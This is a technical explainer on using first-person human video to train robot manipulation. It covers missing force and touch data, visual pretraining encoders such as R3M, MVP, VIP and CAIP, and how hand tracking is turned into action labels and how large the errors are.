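Companies that film people to train robots can avoid some of these losses by choosing busy people and telling them to keep their hands in view. According to the draft description of Human Archive's *Ego500*, which contains 500 hours of people at work, hands are engaged in 92 per cent of the footage. That figure comes from the seller, and software can't always track an engaged hand, so it isn't comparable with the 7 per cent from *Ego4D*.

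### Slips and failed attempts

A robot trained only on smooth performances may not be able to recover when a cup starts to slide out of its gripper. Human video could help, since people often fumble things and recover. It is hard to tell how often the footage shows this, because the labels weren't designed to count it. One *Ego4D* narration reads "C drops the plate", which might describe an accident or someone setting a plate down.

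Among the collections with 3D hand poses, Assembly101 is the clearest source of human mistakes. Rerun's *EgoExo Forge*, a tool for viewing several such datasets together, describes Assembly101's 4,321 videos of people building and taking apart toy vehicles as rich in mistakes and corrections. Many of these mistakes may be steps done in the wrong order, such as fitting a wheel before the axle is in place. A robot can learn from them to recognize when a step needs undoing, but they are less help in learning to catch a part as it slips.

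Selection probably makes slips even rarer. Yuan and colleagues keep actions with a recognisable goal and a visible completion. Someone who tries to open a jar, fails and puts it down has not completed anything, so such a filter could easily remove the attempt. VITRA's software might also cut a fumble into pieces, because a hand that loses its grip and tries again slows down several times. GPT-4.1 could then label one piece "N/A" or describe it as an ordinary grasp.

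People are also so practiced at everyday tasks that they often correct errors well before anything visibly goes wrong. An experienced cook chopping onions makes tiny changes in pressure on the knife, but the video shows a clean cut and almost no trace of those corrections.

### What it takes to turn a bottle cap

Video leaves out much of even a simple action, such as opening the bottle from the first section. The table lists what a robot would need to know to open it as the person does, assuming a clear view from an ordinary head-worn camera. "Inferable" means that a person or a model could make a reasonable estimate from the video, though not necessarily one precise enough to control a robot.

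| Quantity | In the video | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Position and tilt of the bottle | Visible | Software still has to estimate its distance from the camera |
| Direction and angle of each turn | Visible | Ridges or printing on the cap move with it |
| Moment the fingers reach the cap | Inferable | The hand often covers its own fingertips |
| Bend of each finger | Inferable | Hand-tracking software fills in hidden joints |
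| Width of the cap | Inferable | The hand and the bottle give a sense of scale |
| Weight of the bottle | Inferable | Size and water level are good clues, unless the bottle is opaque |
| Large slips | Inferable | The fingers turn and the cap doesn't |
| Friction between skin and cap | Absent | Water or grease is a clue, but gives no value |
| Grip force | Absent | A hard cap looks the same however tightly someone holds it |
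| Torque, or twisting force | Absent | Nothing moves until the seal breaks |
| Pressure on each fingertip | Absent | The contact is hidden, and skin shows little |
| Muscle effort | Absent | Opposing muscles can tense to steady the wrist without moving it |

The absent quantities depend on one another. Suppose a thumb and a finger press on opposite sides of a cap of radius *r*, each with force *N*, and let μ be the coefficient of friction, which measures how well skin grips plastic. The largest torque they can apply before they slip is

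$$\tau_{\max} = 2\mu N r$$

If a bottle cap has a radius of 14 millimetres, its seal breaks at 0.7 newton-metres and the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, each of two fingers has to press with at least 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. If the fingers are wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 100 newtons. These figures are illustrative, and real caps have ridges that improve grip. But videos of the dry and wet grips would look almost the same, and a robot that copied the dry grip with a wet gripper would slip.

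A model could estimate some forces from motion, since an object's acceleration depends on the net force on it. Someone who swings a full bottle upwards must be pulling harder than its weight, and with a guess at the mass a model could estimate by how much. Grip force can't be estimated this way, because the thumb and finger push in opposite directions and their pushes cancel out. The cap stays where it is whether they press with 50 newtons or 100. Motion also doesn't show how hard the hand is twisting before the seal breaks, because the seal resists with an equal and opposite torque.

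Sound can narrow the range. The seal cracks audibly when the torque is large enough to break it, so a robot with a microphone could learn when to stop twisting so hard. Grauman and colleagues cite research in which sound helped software distinguish actions that look alike. About 69 per cent of *Ego4D* has audio, but the factory clips in *Egocentric-100K* have none.

Soft objects give away more than hard ones. As the right hand twists the cap, the left hand may squeeze a dent into the thin plastic of the bottle. For a small dent, the force is roughly

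$$F \approx kx$$

where *x* is the depth of the dent and *k* is the stiffness of the material. The video shows *x*, more or less, but a model has to guess *k*, and a cheap water bottle and a sturdy reusable one may differ several times over. A sponge or a lump of dough has the same problem, though someone who has squeezed many sponges has a fair idea of what a given dent means. A model that has only watched them has never felt a force to compare with the dent.

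A person who changes grip, fetches a cloth or braces the bottle against their chest is probably dealing with a tight cap. These signs are rough, but a robot could learn from them what to try when its first twist fails. A filter for tidy, complete actions is likely to discard these moments.

### Gloves that record touch

Several teams have tried to supply the missing signals by putting sensors on the wearer's hands. *OPENTOUCH* (2025) introduced what its authors call the first dataset to synchronise first-person video with touch and hand pose in everyday settings. In one example, the wearer double-clicks a button with the middle finger. Even hand tracking may miss such a slight movement, but the pressure readings capture both clicks. In another, the wearer touches a transparent object, and the contact is hard to work out from the images but produces a clear pattern in the touch readings.

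*TouchAnything* (2026) describes EgoTouch, a 20-hour dataset covering 208 tasks and more than 1,000 objects, indoors and outdoors. The wearer has a camera on the head and one on each wrist, gloves that track the fingers, and a 16-by-16 grid of pressure sensors on each palm. The wrist cameras give a close view of contacts that the head camera might miss. Every video frame comes with hand positions and a pressure map for both hands.

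The equipment in *EgoTac* (2026) is similar. Its gloves have more than 120 force-sensing points per hand, along with 11 motion sensors, and the head camera measures depth as well as colour. *DexHLM* (November 2026) also records whole-body motion, along with the paths of objects and touch from 256 points on each glove. Its data is meant for humanoid robots that have to walk while carrying things, where the grip on a box depends partly on how the legs are moving.

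For the bottle cap, gloves like these would supply some of the missing rows in the table, such as when each finger touched the cap and how firmly it pressed. They would probably not measure the torque, because sensors of this type usually register how hard something pushes into the surface, not how hard it drags sideways. Researchers could use the pressure to calculate the most torque the fingers could have applied, but only if they knew the friction. The glove also changes the friction, since fabric grips the cap instead of skin, and it may dull the touch the wearer relies on to adjust the grip.

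Touch data is also scarce. EgoTouch has 20 hours, about 0.5 per cent of *Ego4D*'s total, and every new hour requires someone to put on and calibrate the equipment. Sensor gloves are also more intrusive than a head camera, and a factory worker might find it hard to sew in two layers of them.

Researchers therefore hope to use a small amount of touch data to add estimates of touch to ordinary video. *TouchAnything* and *EgoTac* train models to predict the pressure on the hand from first-person video, using the gloves' readings as the correct answers. *DexHLM* uses predicted contact to correct other estimates. If the model predicts that a finger is touching a box but the reconstructed finger is a centimetre above it, the software can adjust the position of the finger or the path of the box. This could make pseudo-action labels more accurate at the moment of grasping, when they tend to be weakest.

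Predicting whether a finger touches something is easier than predicting how hard it presses. A model can learn that people hold eggs gently and hammers firmly, which may be good enough for many objects. But it can't learn to predict a difference in force when nothing related to that difference is visible or audible in the video. Suppose half the caps in the training data are tight and need 50 newtons per finger, while the other half are loose and need 10. If they look and sound the same, a model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 30 newtons for all of them, which is three times what the loose caps need and too little to open the tight ones.

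## Pretraining visual features on first-person video

From 2022, robotics laboratories used first-person video to train only a robot's image encoder, the part of its software that processes images. They then froze the encoder's parameters and trained a small policy on top of it with a few dozen robot demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations are far too few to teach a network with millions of parameters what a mug looks like from every angle, but they may be enough for a small network that receives good features. The method also doesn't need hand tracking, which *Ego4D* lacks.

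### R3M

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trained an encoder on *Ego4D* clips and their narrations. Its training loss had three terms, meant to make the features capture how a scene changes, capture which objects matter to the task, and leave out everything else.

The time-contrastive loss deals with change. The training software takes three frames from a clip, *i*, *j* and *k*, in the order in which they occur, and one frame from a different video. The encoder's features for each frame are *z*, with *z′* for the frame from the other video. The similarity *S* of two frames is minus the distance between their features, and the loss is

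$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}+e^{S(z_i,z_k)}+e^{S(z_i,z')}}$$

In a clip of someone opening a bottle, frame *i* might show the hand reaching for the cap, *j* the fingers on it, and *k* the cap in the air. If the distance from *i* is 1 to *j*, 2 to *k* and 3 to the unrelated frame, the fraction is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If all three distances were equal, the fraction would be a third and the loss would be 1.10. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to represent things that change steadily during the clip, such as the positions of the hand and the cap. The wearer's head also moves, so the features probably encode some of that motion.

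For the video-language loss, a second network, *G*, takes the features of the clip's opening frame, *z*₀, the features of a later frame, and the narration, *l*. It scores how well the change between the frames matches the narration.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} = -\log \frac{e^{G(z_0,z_j,l)}}{e^{G(z_0,z_j,l)}+e^{G(z_0,z_i,l)}+e^{G(z'_0,z'_j,l)}}$$

For "C opens the bottle", the score should be higher when the later frame shows the cap coming off than when it shows the hand still reaching. It should also be higher than the score for two frames of somebody ironing. The encoder can help produce these scores only if its features distinguish open bottles from closed ones.

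The full training error adds a penalty on the size of the features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+10^{-5}\lVert z\rVert_1+10^{-5}\lVert z\rVert_2$$

The term ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values, so training pushes a feature towards zero unless it helps reduce the other terms. Nair and colleagues reasoned that a policy trained on few demonstrations soon drifts into situations they don't cover, and that fewer active features would make those situations look more familiar.

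They tested the encoder on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, hammering a nail and turning a pen in a robot hand. A two-layer policy on top of the encoder learned from 5 to 100 demonstrations and succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time on average. That was over 20 percentage points better than a network trained from scratch on the demonstrations. It was also over 10 points better than the same policy with features from CLIP, an encoder trained to match web images with captions, or from MoCo, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture. The scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because the team tested each policy every 1,000 training steps and kept its best result.

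Removing the language loss from R3M lowered the average success rate to 53.2 per cent, while removing the sparsity penalty lowered it only to 59.4. Nair and colleagues also trained MoCo on the same *Ego4D* frames to separate the effect of the footage from that of the training method. In a simulated kitchen, the policy succeeded 34 per cent of the time with MoCo trained on ImageNet's web photographs, 42 per cent with MoCo trained on *Ego4D*, and 53 per cent with R3M, so the footage accounted for less than half of the gain.

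The team then tested a robot arm in a graduate student's apartment, giving it 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks. The robot succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts with R3M and 24 per cent with CLIP. The two performed similarly at closing a drawer. In ten attempts at each of the harder tasks, the R3M policy put lettuce in a pan six times and folded a towel four times, while the CLIP policy failed every attempt at both.

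### Filling in hidden patches

MVP, short for masked visual pretraining, uses no narration and treats each video frame as a separate photograph. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022) introduced it in simulation, and Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training*, moved it to real robots. The training software cuts an image *I* into small squares and hides 75 per cent of them. The encoder *E* processes the visible squares, and a decoder *D* reconstructs the picture from the result. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction:

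$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \lVert D(E(I_{\text{visible}})) - I \rVert^2$$

To fill in a hidden bottle cap, the networks have to use the neck of the bottle and the position of the fingers. Unlike R3M's training error, the reconstruction error has no term for what happens next or for language, and a mistake in the tablecloth counts as much as a mistake in the cap. After training, researchers discard the decoder and freeze the encoder.

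Radosavovic and colleagues pretrained MVP on 4.5 million images. About 2.6 million were frames from *Ego4D*, sampled every five seconds, and 1.2 million came from ImageNet. The rest came from other videos of people handling objects. In tests on a real robot arm, policies with MVP features needed half as many demonstrations as policies with CLIP features to reach the same success rate.

When the arm had to pick up eight kinds of fruit, it succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts with MVP and 31.3 per cent with R3M. In Nair and colleagues' earlier tests in a simulated kitchen, the success rate was 53 per cent with R3M and 27 per cent with MVP. The teams used different robots, cameras and tasks, and each found its own encoder better. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* (2023) later found that the ranking of encoders also depends on how the policy learns.

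### A reward from a goal image

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, started from the same footage and network design as R3M, but they wanted the encoder to supply a reward as well as features. A reward is a number that indicates whether the robot's last movement helped. The user provides a photograph *g* of the finished task, such as a closed drawer. If φ is the encoder and *o* the camera image, the reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the goal:

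$$R_t = \lVert \phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\rVert$$

If a push on the drawer reduces the distance from 5 to 4, the reward is 1. If the arm catches the handle and pulls the drawer further open, so that the distance rises from 5 to 7, the reward is −2.

This works only if the distance shrinks steadily as the task progresses. VIP's training therefore treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and makes the distance *d* stand for the number of steps remaining:

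$$d_t \approx 1 + \gamma\, d_{t+1}$$

Here γ is a number just below 1, which makes distant future steps count for less. The equation relates each frame to the next and contains no actions, so training needs only ordinary video. R3M's time-contrastive loss compares distances between only a few sampled frames, and the distance to the goal can rise and fall along the way.

In simulation, a planner tried many sequences of movements and chose among them by VIP reward. It completed about 30 per cent of the tasks, and 44 per cent when it could try more sequences. When the reward came from R3M's features instead, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found movements that raised the reward without advancing the task.

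Ma, Sodhani and colleagues also gave a real arm about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks and used the reward to give more weight to moments that made progress. The arm succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, compared with 32.5 per cent when it imitated every moment equally. With R3M's features, it succeeded in 37.5 per cent of attempts with the weighting and 15 per cent without it. The arm never folded a towel with R3M, though Nair and colleagues' arm had done so in four attempts out of ten.

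### Whether first-person footage was the cause

R3M, MVP and VIP all relied on *Ego4D*. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) tested whether its first-person viewpoint and frequent views of hands explained their results, by changing only the pretraining images. They trained the same patch-filling network on a million images from each of five collections: ImageNet, *Ego4D*, Kinetics (YouTube clips of all sorts of human action), 100 Days of Hands (YouTube videos of people handling household objects) and RoboNet (robots moving objects around in bins). They then trained each encoder further along with the policy, rather than freezing it, using 50 demonstrations for each real task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

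| Pretraining images | 13 simulated tasks | Stacking blocks (real) | Pouring (real) | Toasting (real) | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72 | 68 | 44 | 10 | 41 |
| *Ego4D* | 74 | 64 | 19 | 0 | 28 |
| Kinetics | 69 | 72 | 50 | 10 | 44 |
| 100 Days of Hands | 67 | 55 | 19 | 40 | 38 |
| RoboNet | 65 | 76 | 13 | 0 | 30 |
| None | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Ego4D* came first in simulation and last among the five on the real robot. Each real-robot average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 16-point gap between *Ego4D* and Kinetics is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference and could be chance. But when the team repeated the real-robot tests with another training method and another type of network, *Ego4D* again did worse than ImageNet, Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands, scoring 25 per cent against 32, 31 and 44 respectively. These results make it hard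 to argue that the earlier encoders worked because of the first-person viewpoint, though they don't show that first-person footage is bad for robots.

Dasari and colleagues think variety may be the reason. Frames from one long *Ego4D* video look much alike, and some everyday objects rarely appear, whereas the images in ImageNet and the YouTube collections were chosen to cover many kinds of things. As a small check, the team trained one encoder on half a million ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories and another on the same number from 500 categories. Their real-world success rates were 46 and 37 per cent, respectively.

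Showing hands in the images may matter too. An even mix of a million images from all five collections gave 41 per cent. Adding a million images from 100 Days of Hands raised this to 60, while adding a million from *Ego4D* lowered it to 36. Footage of hands at work can evidently help even when it isn't from a head-worn camera.

The experiment also cast doubt on the simulations used in most earlier comparisons. Across all the encoders, simulated scores accounted for only 32 per cent of the variation in real ones. Dasari and colleagues call the two almost entirely uncorrelated, which is too strong, since 32 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. But simulated scores that track real ones this loosely can't settle which of two similar encoders is better. They can also mislead researchers about other choices, such as whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the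 policy during training. Dropout usually improved block stacking on the real robot and often harmed it in simulation.

This helps to explain why Jing, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Visual Pre-training for Robot Manipulation*, favoured first-person video. They cut a one-second clip around each *Ego4D* narration, which removes much of the idle footage, and compared the clips with ImageNet in simulation. With contrastive training and a frozen encoder, the *Ego4D* clips scored 40.5 per cent against ImageNet's 31.1 in a simulated kitchen, and 61.2 against 54.1 on a set of tabletop tasks. With patch-filling, they did better than ImageNet in the kitchen but not on the tabletop. *Ego4D* had also led in Dasari and colleagues' simulations, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Selecting clips around narrations may also have helped, but Jing and colleagues didn't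 compare them with randomly chosen clips.

### More footage and more kinds of footage

Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, assembled 17 simulated tasks from seven benchmarks, covering walking, navigating a house and manipulating objects. No existing encoder was best on every task. Policies using R3M succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the tabletop tasks but 23 per cent of the time at finding a named object in a house, where policies using CLIP succeeded 57 per cent of the time.

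The team then trained patch-filling encoders on increasingly large mixtures of data. Training on Ego4D alone gave an average success rate of 63.5 per cent. Adding about 750,000 frames from other videos of people handling objects raised the average to 64.4 per cent. Ego4D with about 800,000 frames of indoor navigation gave 67.1 per cent, and all three sources together gave 67.2 per cent. Adding ImageNet to these three brought the training set to 5.6 million images and raised the average to 68.7 per cent. The team released this last encoder as VC-1.

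Majumdar and colleagues conclude that variety seems to matter more than quantity. The results by benchmark suggest, more narrowly, that the navigation footage helped with tasks that resembled it. Nearly all of the improvement from that footage came on the two navigation benchmarks, where success rose by about 10 and 15 points. Gains and losses almost cancelled out on the other five, so a robot arm working at a table would have gained little.

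Training all of VC-1 along with the policy, instead of keeping the encoder frozen, added between 7 and 11 points on the three benchmarks with plenty of training data. With only a few demonstrations, it cut success on the tabletop tasks from 89 per cent to 23, probably because a network with 307 million parameters memorised the few examples it had. Continuing the patch-filling on images from the robot's own demonstrations, and then freezing the encoder again, raised the tabletop score from 89 to 96 per cent and the score on four tasks with a real arm from 70 to 85.

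### Changed lighting and clutter

A robot that learns to open a microwave in daylight should still be able to open it under a lamp. In *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 15 frozen encoders in simulation, then changed the lighting and textures or added objects to the scene. R3M and VIP did very well before these changes. Afterward, the best encoder designed for manipulation ranked only seventh, behind several trained on ImageNet.

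Accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs didn't predict which encoders would cope. Among vision transformers, the type of network that MVP and VC-1 use, a better guide was how well the network's attention separated objects from their background. Attention is the weight the network gives to each patch of an image. Burns and colleagues compared the heavily weighted area *A* with the true outline of the objects, *B*, using the Jaccard index:

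$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. An encoder that singles out the microwave handle probably gives the policy similar features whether or not a box of sugar is beside it, but MVP's attention shifted to the sugar box.

The team then trained a real robot with 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver, and tested it with the light coming from a new direction and the screwdriver in new places. The robot succeeded in four of ten attempts with an encoder that scored well on the index, and in none with MVP. This test covered only one task and two encoders, so the evidence comes mainly from the simulated results.

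### What replaced frozen encoders

Robot developers have since moved to VLAs, which usually take their image encoder from a model trained on web data. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives RT-2, OpenVLA, π0.5 and GR00T as well-known examples. One widely used encoder, SigLIP 2, learned from images and captions. *Perceiving and Predicting Dynamic Sports* (2026) identifies it as the visual part of many vision-language models. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images without captions.

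First-person video is now often used to further train an existing large model. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes EgoVLA, which trains a vision-language model on such video to predict wrist and hand movements. *Ego-CEVR* (2026) further trains an existing video generator on first-person clips to predict future frames, then takes features from inside it without generating any video when the robot runs.

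To try to improve SigLIP 2, a modern encoder, Sharma and colleagues trained it further on 32,041 hours of first-person video and 88 hours of robot recordings. They paired each image with the positions of 21 points on each hand over roughly the next two seconds. A separate network condensed this movement into a list of numbers. Training brought this list closer to the features of the matching image and instruction and pushed it away from those of other images. An image of a hand above a soap dispenser should therefore end up near the movement of pressing down. The team then discarded the movement network and froze the encoder, which they call CAIP.

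The team trained a new policy for each encoder on six tasks, using a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands and mostly 200 demonstrations per task. The average success rates were 76 per cent with CAIP, 43 with a larger version of SigLIP 2 than the one CAIP started from, 42 with both DINOv2 and MVP, 27 with VC-1 and 17 with R3M. CAIP's advantage over SigLIP 2 was largest for folding shorts (69 per cent against 4) and small for dispensing soap (100 against 94). CAIP's policies still did worse in brighter light. On the three tasks that the team repeated under those conditions, their success rate fell from 81 per cent to 51, though MVP's fell further, from 52 to 6.

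The advantage nearly disappeared on a simulated arm with a simple gripper, where CAIP succeeded in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8 per cent) and SigLIP 2 in 26 of 36 (72.2 per cent). CAIP's features may suit robots with humanlike hands best, and Sharma and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the method transfers to other grippers.

More training data did improve CAIP's scores on the same simulated tasks. Versions trained on 20 and 50 per cent of the data scored only 50.0 and 61.1 per cent. But Sharma and colleagues report no score for the smaller SigLIP 2 encoder before this training, so the results don't show how much the training improved it.

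It is also unclear how much of CAIP's success comes from the video itself, because the team didn't train SigLIP 2 on the same images without the hand movements. The movements probably matter a great deal, since VC-1 and R3M learned from first-person video without them and did worse than SigLIP 2, although they used far less footage. But when Sharma and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the hand movements directly, instead of matching them to images, it learned no useful features. Software had to estimate the hand positions in most of the 32,000 hours, because only a small part of the footage came from people wearing tracking gloves or a headset that follows the hands.

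## How video is turned into action labels

Imitation learning requires action labels, but a head-worn camera records only images, so software has to estimate the wearer's movements afterwards. Li and colleagues did this for VITRA without human help and did not use the annotations that came with their source videos. The ten-second clip of someone opening a bottle can go through the same steps.

### Finding the hands and the camera

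A hand looks smaller through a wide-angle lens than through a narrow-angle one, so software must account for the lens to estimate distance. Li and colleagues estimate the lens's properties from the video itself and correct any strong distortion. They also split long recordings into overlapping 20-second clips, which are easier to process.

The hand-tracking program comes from *HaWoR* (2025). In each frame, it fits MANO, an adjustable 3D model of a human hand, to the picture. This gives the wrist's position and orientation relative to the camera, and the angles of 15 finger joints. MANO always has five complete fingers, so when the cap hides a fingertip, the program still outputs a plausible position for it. HaWoR can also estimate movement across frames in which it loses the hand, but Li and colleagues left this part out because its estimates were less reliable on everyday video. *HaWoR*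 describes the program's speed as far from real time.

Another program calculates how the camera moved by tracking how fixed parts of the scene, such as the edge of the table, shift across the picture. With a single lens, a small movement in a small room looks the same as a large movement in a large one, so a separate network estimates distances in metres to set the scale. Li and colleagues then combine the hand and camera paths.

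### Removing the wearer's head movements

*EgoScale* expresses this combination in two short formulas:

$$W(t) = T(t)\,H(t), \qquad \Delta W(t) = W(0)^{-1}\,W(t)$$

Each symbol stands for a pose, which is a position and an orientation. *H*(*t*) is the wrist's pose relative to the camera at time *t*, and *T*(*t*) is the camera's pose in the world frame, a set of axes fixed to the room. Multiplying them gives *W*(*t*), the wrist's pose in the room. *W*(0) is the wrist's pose at the start of the action chunk, and the exponent −1 means its inverse, which undoes that pose. Δ*W*(*t*) is how the wrist has moved and turned since the chunk began, measured along the wrist's starting axes. VITRA also records relative motion, but from each video frame to the next.

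Suppose nothing rotates, so that only positions matter, and write them in centimetres as (right, up, forward) from the camera's starting point. The wrist begins at (0, 0, 30). The wearer's head then moves 5 cm to the right while the hand stays still. From the camera, the wrist is now at (−5, 0, 30), and a label based on the picture alone would be a 5 cm movement to the left. Adding the camera's own position removes the mistake:

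$$W(t) = (5,0,0) + (-5,0,30) = (0,0,30)$$

$$\Delta W(t) = (0,0,30) - (0,0,30) = (0,0,0)$$

The correct label is no movement. If the software had estimated the head's movement at 4 cm, the label would still contain 1 cm of false movement to the left.

Distance from the camera is particularly hard to estimate. *EgoForce* (2026) notes that depth estimates are unreliable at close range, which is where a wearer's hands usually are. Researchers can miss these errors when they check a track by drawing it over the video. *StereoHand* (2026) points out that a reconstructed hand can line up with the picture and still be at the wrong depth.

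If the software places the wrist 1 cm too far away throughout the clip, the error cancels in the subtraction. But if the error appears only as the fingers close on the cap, a 40 cm reach is recorded as 41 cm, which is 2.5 per cent too long. A robot with a camera could correct that error during the reach.

The same centimetre could ruin a grip on a cap 3 cm wide. If the error runs straight across the cap, the thumb and finger close along a line 1 cm beyond its centre and only half a centimetre from its far edge. The sides of the cap curve away there, so each fingertip pushes at about 42 degrees to the direction that would press squarely on the surface. With a coefficient of friction μ of 0.5, fingertips start to slide at about 27 degrees. For a cap of radius *r*, the largest error that still gives a firm grip is

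$$e_{\max} = r\,\sin(\arctan \mu) = 1.5 \times 0.447 \approx 0.67\ \text{cm}$$

This treats the fingertips as hard points, and soft fingertips or a ridged cap would allow a little more error. Even so, a label that is almost exactly right for the reach can still be too inaccurate to be of any use for the grip.

### Cutting, captioning and discarding

VITRA's software cuts the recording wherever a wrist slows down, so it may split one opening of the bottle into several clips. The right hand slows as it reaches the cap and again at the end of each twist. Li and colleagues expect this splitting with repeated movements such as wiping, and suggest merging the clips after captioning them. If the fingers do most of the turning, the wrist hardly moves, and tracking noise could determine where the cuts fall.

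After GPT-4.1 captions a clip, another request produces five rewordings of the caption so that the policy doesn't depend on one phrasing. For the bottle, the left hand's instruction might be "hold the bottle" and the right hand's "unscrew the cap".

Li and colleagues tested these choices by training models on differently prepared clips and having them predict how a hand would reach for objects in unfamiliar rooms. The hand started 20 cm from the object, and the score was the closest its fingers came. With 350,000 clips, the average was 9.9 cm. Replacing the careful cuts with a cut every second raised it to 10.5 cm. Leaving the palm's path off the frames given to GPT-4.1 hurt more, raising the average to 11.7 cm.

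On the full dataset, the average distance from the object was 8.8 cm with VITRA's labels, which is still far from touching it, and 14.1 cm with the annotations people had made for the original collections. Those annotations often lack exact start and end times, or describe a longer task than a robot learns at once.

Most pipelines also discard bad footage. *EgoForesight* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes clips from EgoDex that are dark, frozen or blurred, that show too little of the hands, or that have too much camera movement. It also rejects hand tracks if the distance from the wrist to the tip of the middle finger is outside the range of 6 to 35 cm, or if the wrist moves 75 cm or more between frames. At 30 frames a second, the wrist limit allows speeds of up to 22.5 metres per second, so it catches absurd tracks but misses the centimetre-sized errors that matter when handling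 a bottle cap.

### From a human hand to a robot hand

Zhang and colleagues retarget the EgoDex tracks to the Sharpa Wave, a robot hand with five fingers and 22 joints. They take 21 points on the human hand, measure them from the wrist, and lengthen the finger segments by between 10 and 31 per cent to suit the robot's proportions. A solver then looks for the joint angles θ, within the robot's limits, that minimise

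$$\sum_f \left[(1-\beta_f)L_f^{\text{hand}} + \beta_f L_f^{\text{tip}}\right] + 6\beta\,\lVert p_{\text{thumb}} - p_{\text{finger}}\rVert^2 + 0.04\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the fingers *f*. *L*^hand is the error in three points along the finger, and *L*^tip is the error in the position and direction of its tip. The weight β_f sets how much each error counts. In the next term, *p* marks the tips of the robot's thumb and of the finger most involved in a pinch, and β is that finger's weight. The last term penalizes changes from the previous frame's angles, θ_prev, to discourage sudden jumps.

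When the human thumb and finger are *d* centimetres apart, β_f is (4 − *d*)/2, kept between 0 and 0.7. For an open hand, β_f is 0, so the robot copies the overall shape of the fingers. When the thumb and finger are 3 cm apart on the cap, β_f is 0.5, and the fingertips matter as much as the shape. The middle term also pulls the robot's thumb and finger together, but the formula does not represent the cap between them, so the solution may put the fingertips slightly inside it. On a real robot, this might produce a useful but unintended squeeze.

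Zhang and colleagues then smooth the angles, giving each new frame a weight of 0.2. This removes jitter but adds delay. When the fingers close suddenly, the label reflects only about half of the movement after three frames and 89 per cent after ten, a third of a second.

VITRA's labels keep the human joint angles instead of retargeting them to a robot hand. When Li and colleagues later fine-tune the model for a robot hand with 12 degrees of freedom, they pair each robot joint with the closest human joint, and the model learns the differences between the two hands from robot demonstrations.

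The table compares the common formats. Each count is how many numbers a format uses per hand at each time step. Six of those numbers describe the wrist, three for movement and three for rotation.

| Label format | Numbers | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist only | 6 | Fits almost any arm | A gripper still needs a signal to open or close |
| Wrist and five fingertips | 21 | Doesn't depend on one robot hand | Leaves open how the fingers bend |
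| Wrist and robot hand joints | 28 (Sharpa) | Matches the robot's own commands | Adds retargeting error |
| Wrist and human hand joints | 51 (VITRA) | Keeps the full hand pose | The robot must learn the conversion |

The choice of action format depends partly on the footage. Zhang and colleagues use wrists and fingertips for 20,000 hours of in-house video, and add retargeted joints for EgoDex. *EgoScale* uses robot joints throughout its human pretraining and also compares action formats on a robot.

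### How large the errors are

Measuring a hand-tracking error requires a more accurate recording of the same hand, which *Ego4D* lacks. *ActiveMimic* (2026) therefore checks its labelling method on HOT3D, where 66 per cent of left wrists and 62 per cent of right wrists pass its strict test. The stated position tolerance is 0.8 metres, which is so loose that it may be a misprint. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) avoids this measurement problem by replacing its 20 hours of *Ego4D* with video with hand annotations from EgoDex and EgoVerse whenever training requires hand poses.

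In *MetricHand*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested many hand-tracking programs on HOT3D and on ARCTIC, in which objects often hide the hands. HaWoR, the program behind VITRA's labels, placed the joints an average of 17.0 mm from their true positions on HOT3D and 37.3 mm on ARCTIC. Most of the error lies in where the program puts the hand. When Bai and colleagues shifted, turned and resized each reconstructed hand to fit the true one, the average error fell to 5.8 mm on HOT3D and 7.1 mm on ARCTIC. On a third dataset, H2O, *EgoHand* (2026) reports an average error of 17.8 mm for HaWoR, with one result in ten worse than 24 mm.

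Their own program, MetricHand, gathers depth estimates around each joint and roughly halves HaWoR's errors, to 8.6 and 17.5 mm. Moving the hands into the world frame raises the errors to 20.6 and 120.9 mm, because they then include mistakes in the camera's path and the scale of the scene. Part of the 120.9 mm would cancel in a relative label that covers only a second. VITRA uses a different camera tracker, so only the errors measured relative to the camera are much of a guide to the accuracy of its labels.

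A headset has several cameras with known lens properties, but its hand tracking also has errors. In *Accuracy Evaluation of Touch Tasks in Commodity Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2021), people touched physical targets, and the tracked fingertip was on average 16 mm from the target with an Oculus Quest and 15 mm with a Microsoft HoloLens 2. Newer headsets are probably more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues show frames from EgoDex in which the Vision Pro's tracking visibly misses the hand.

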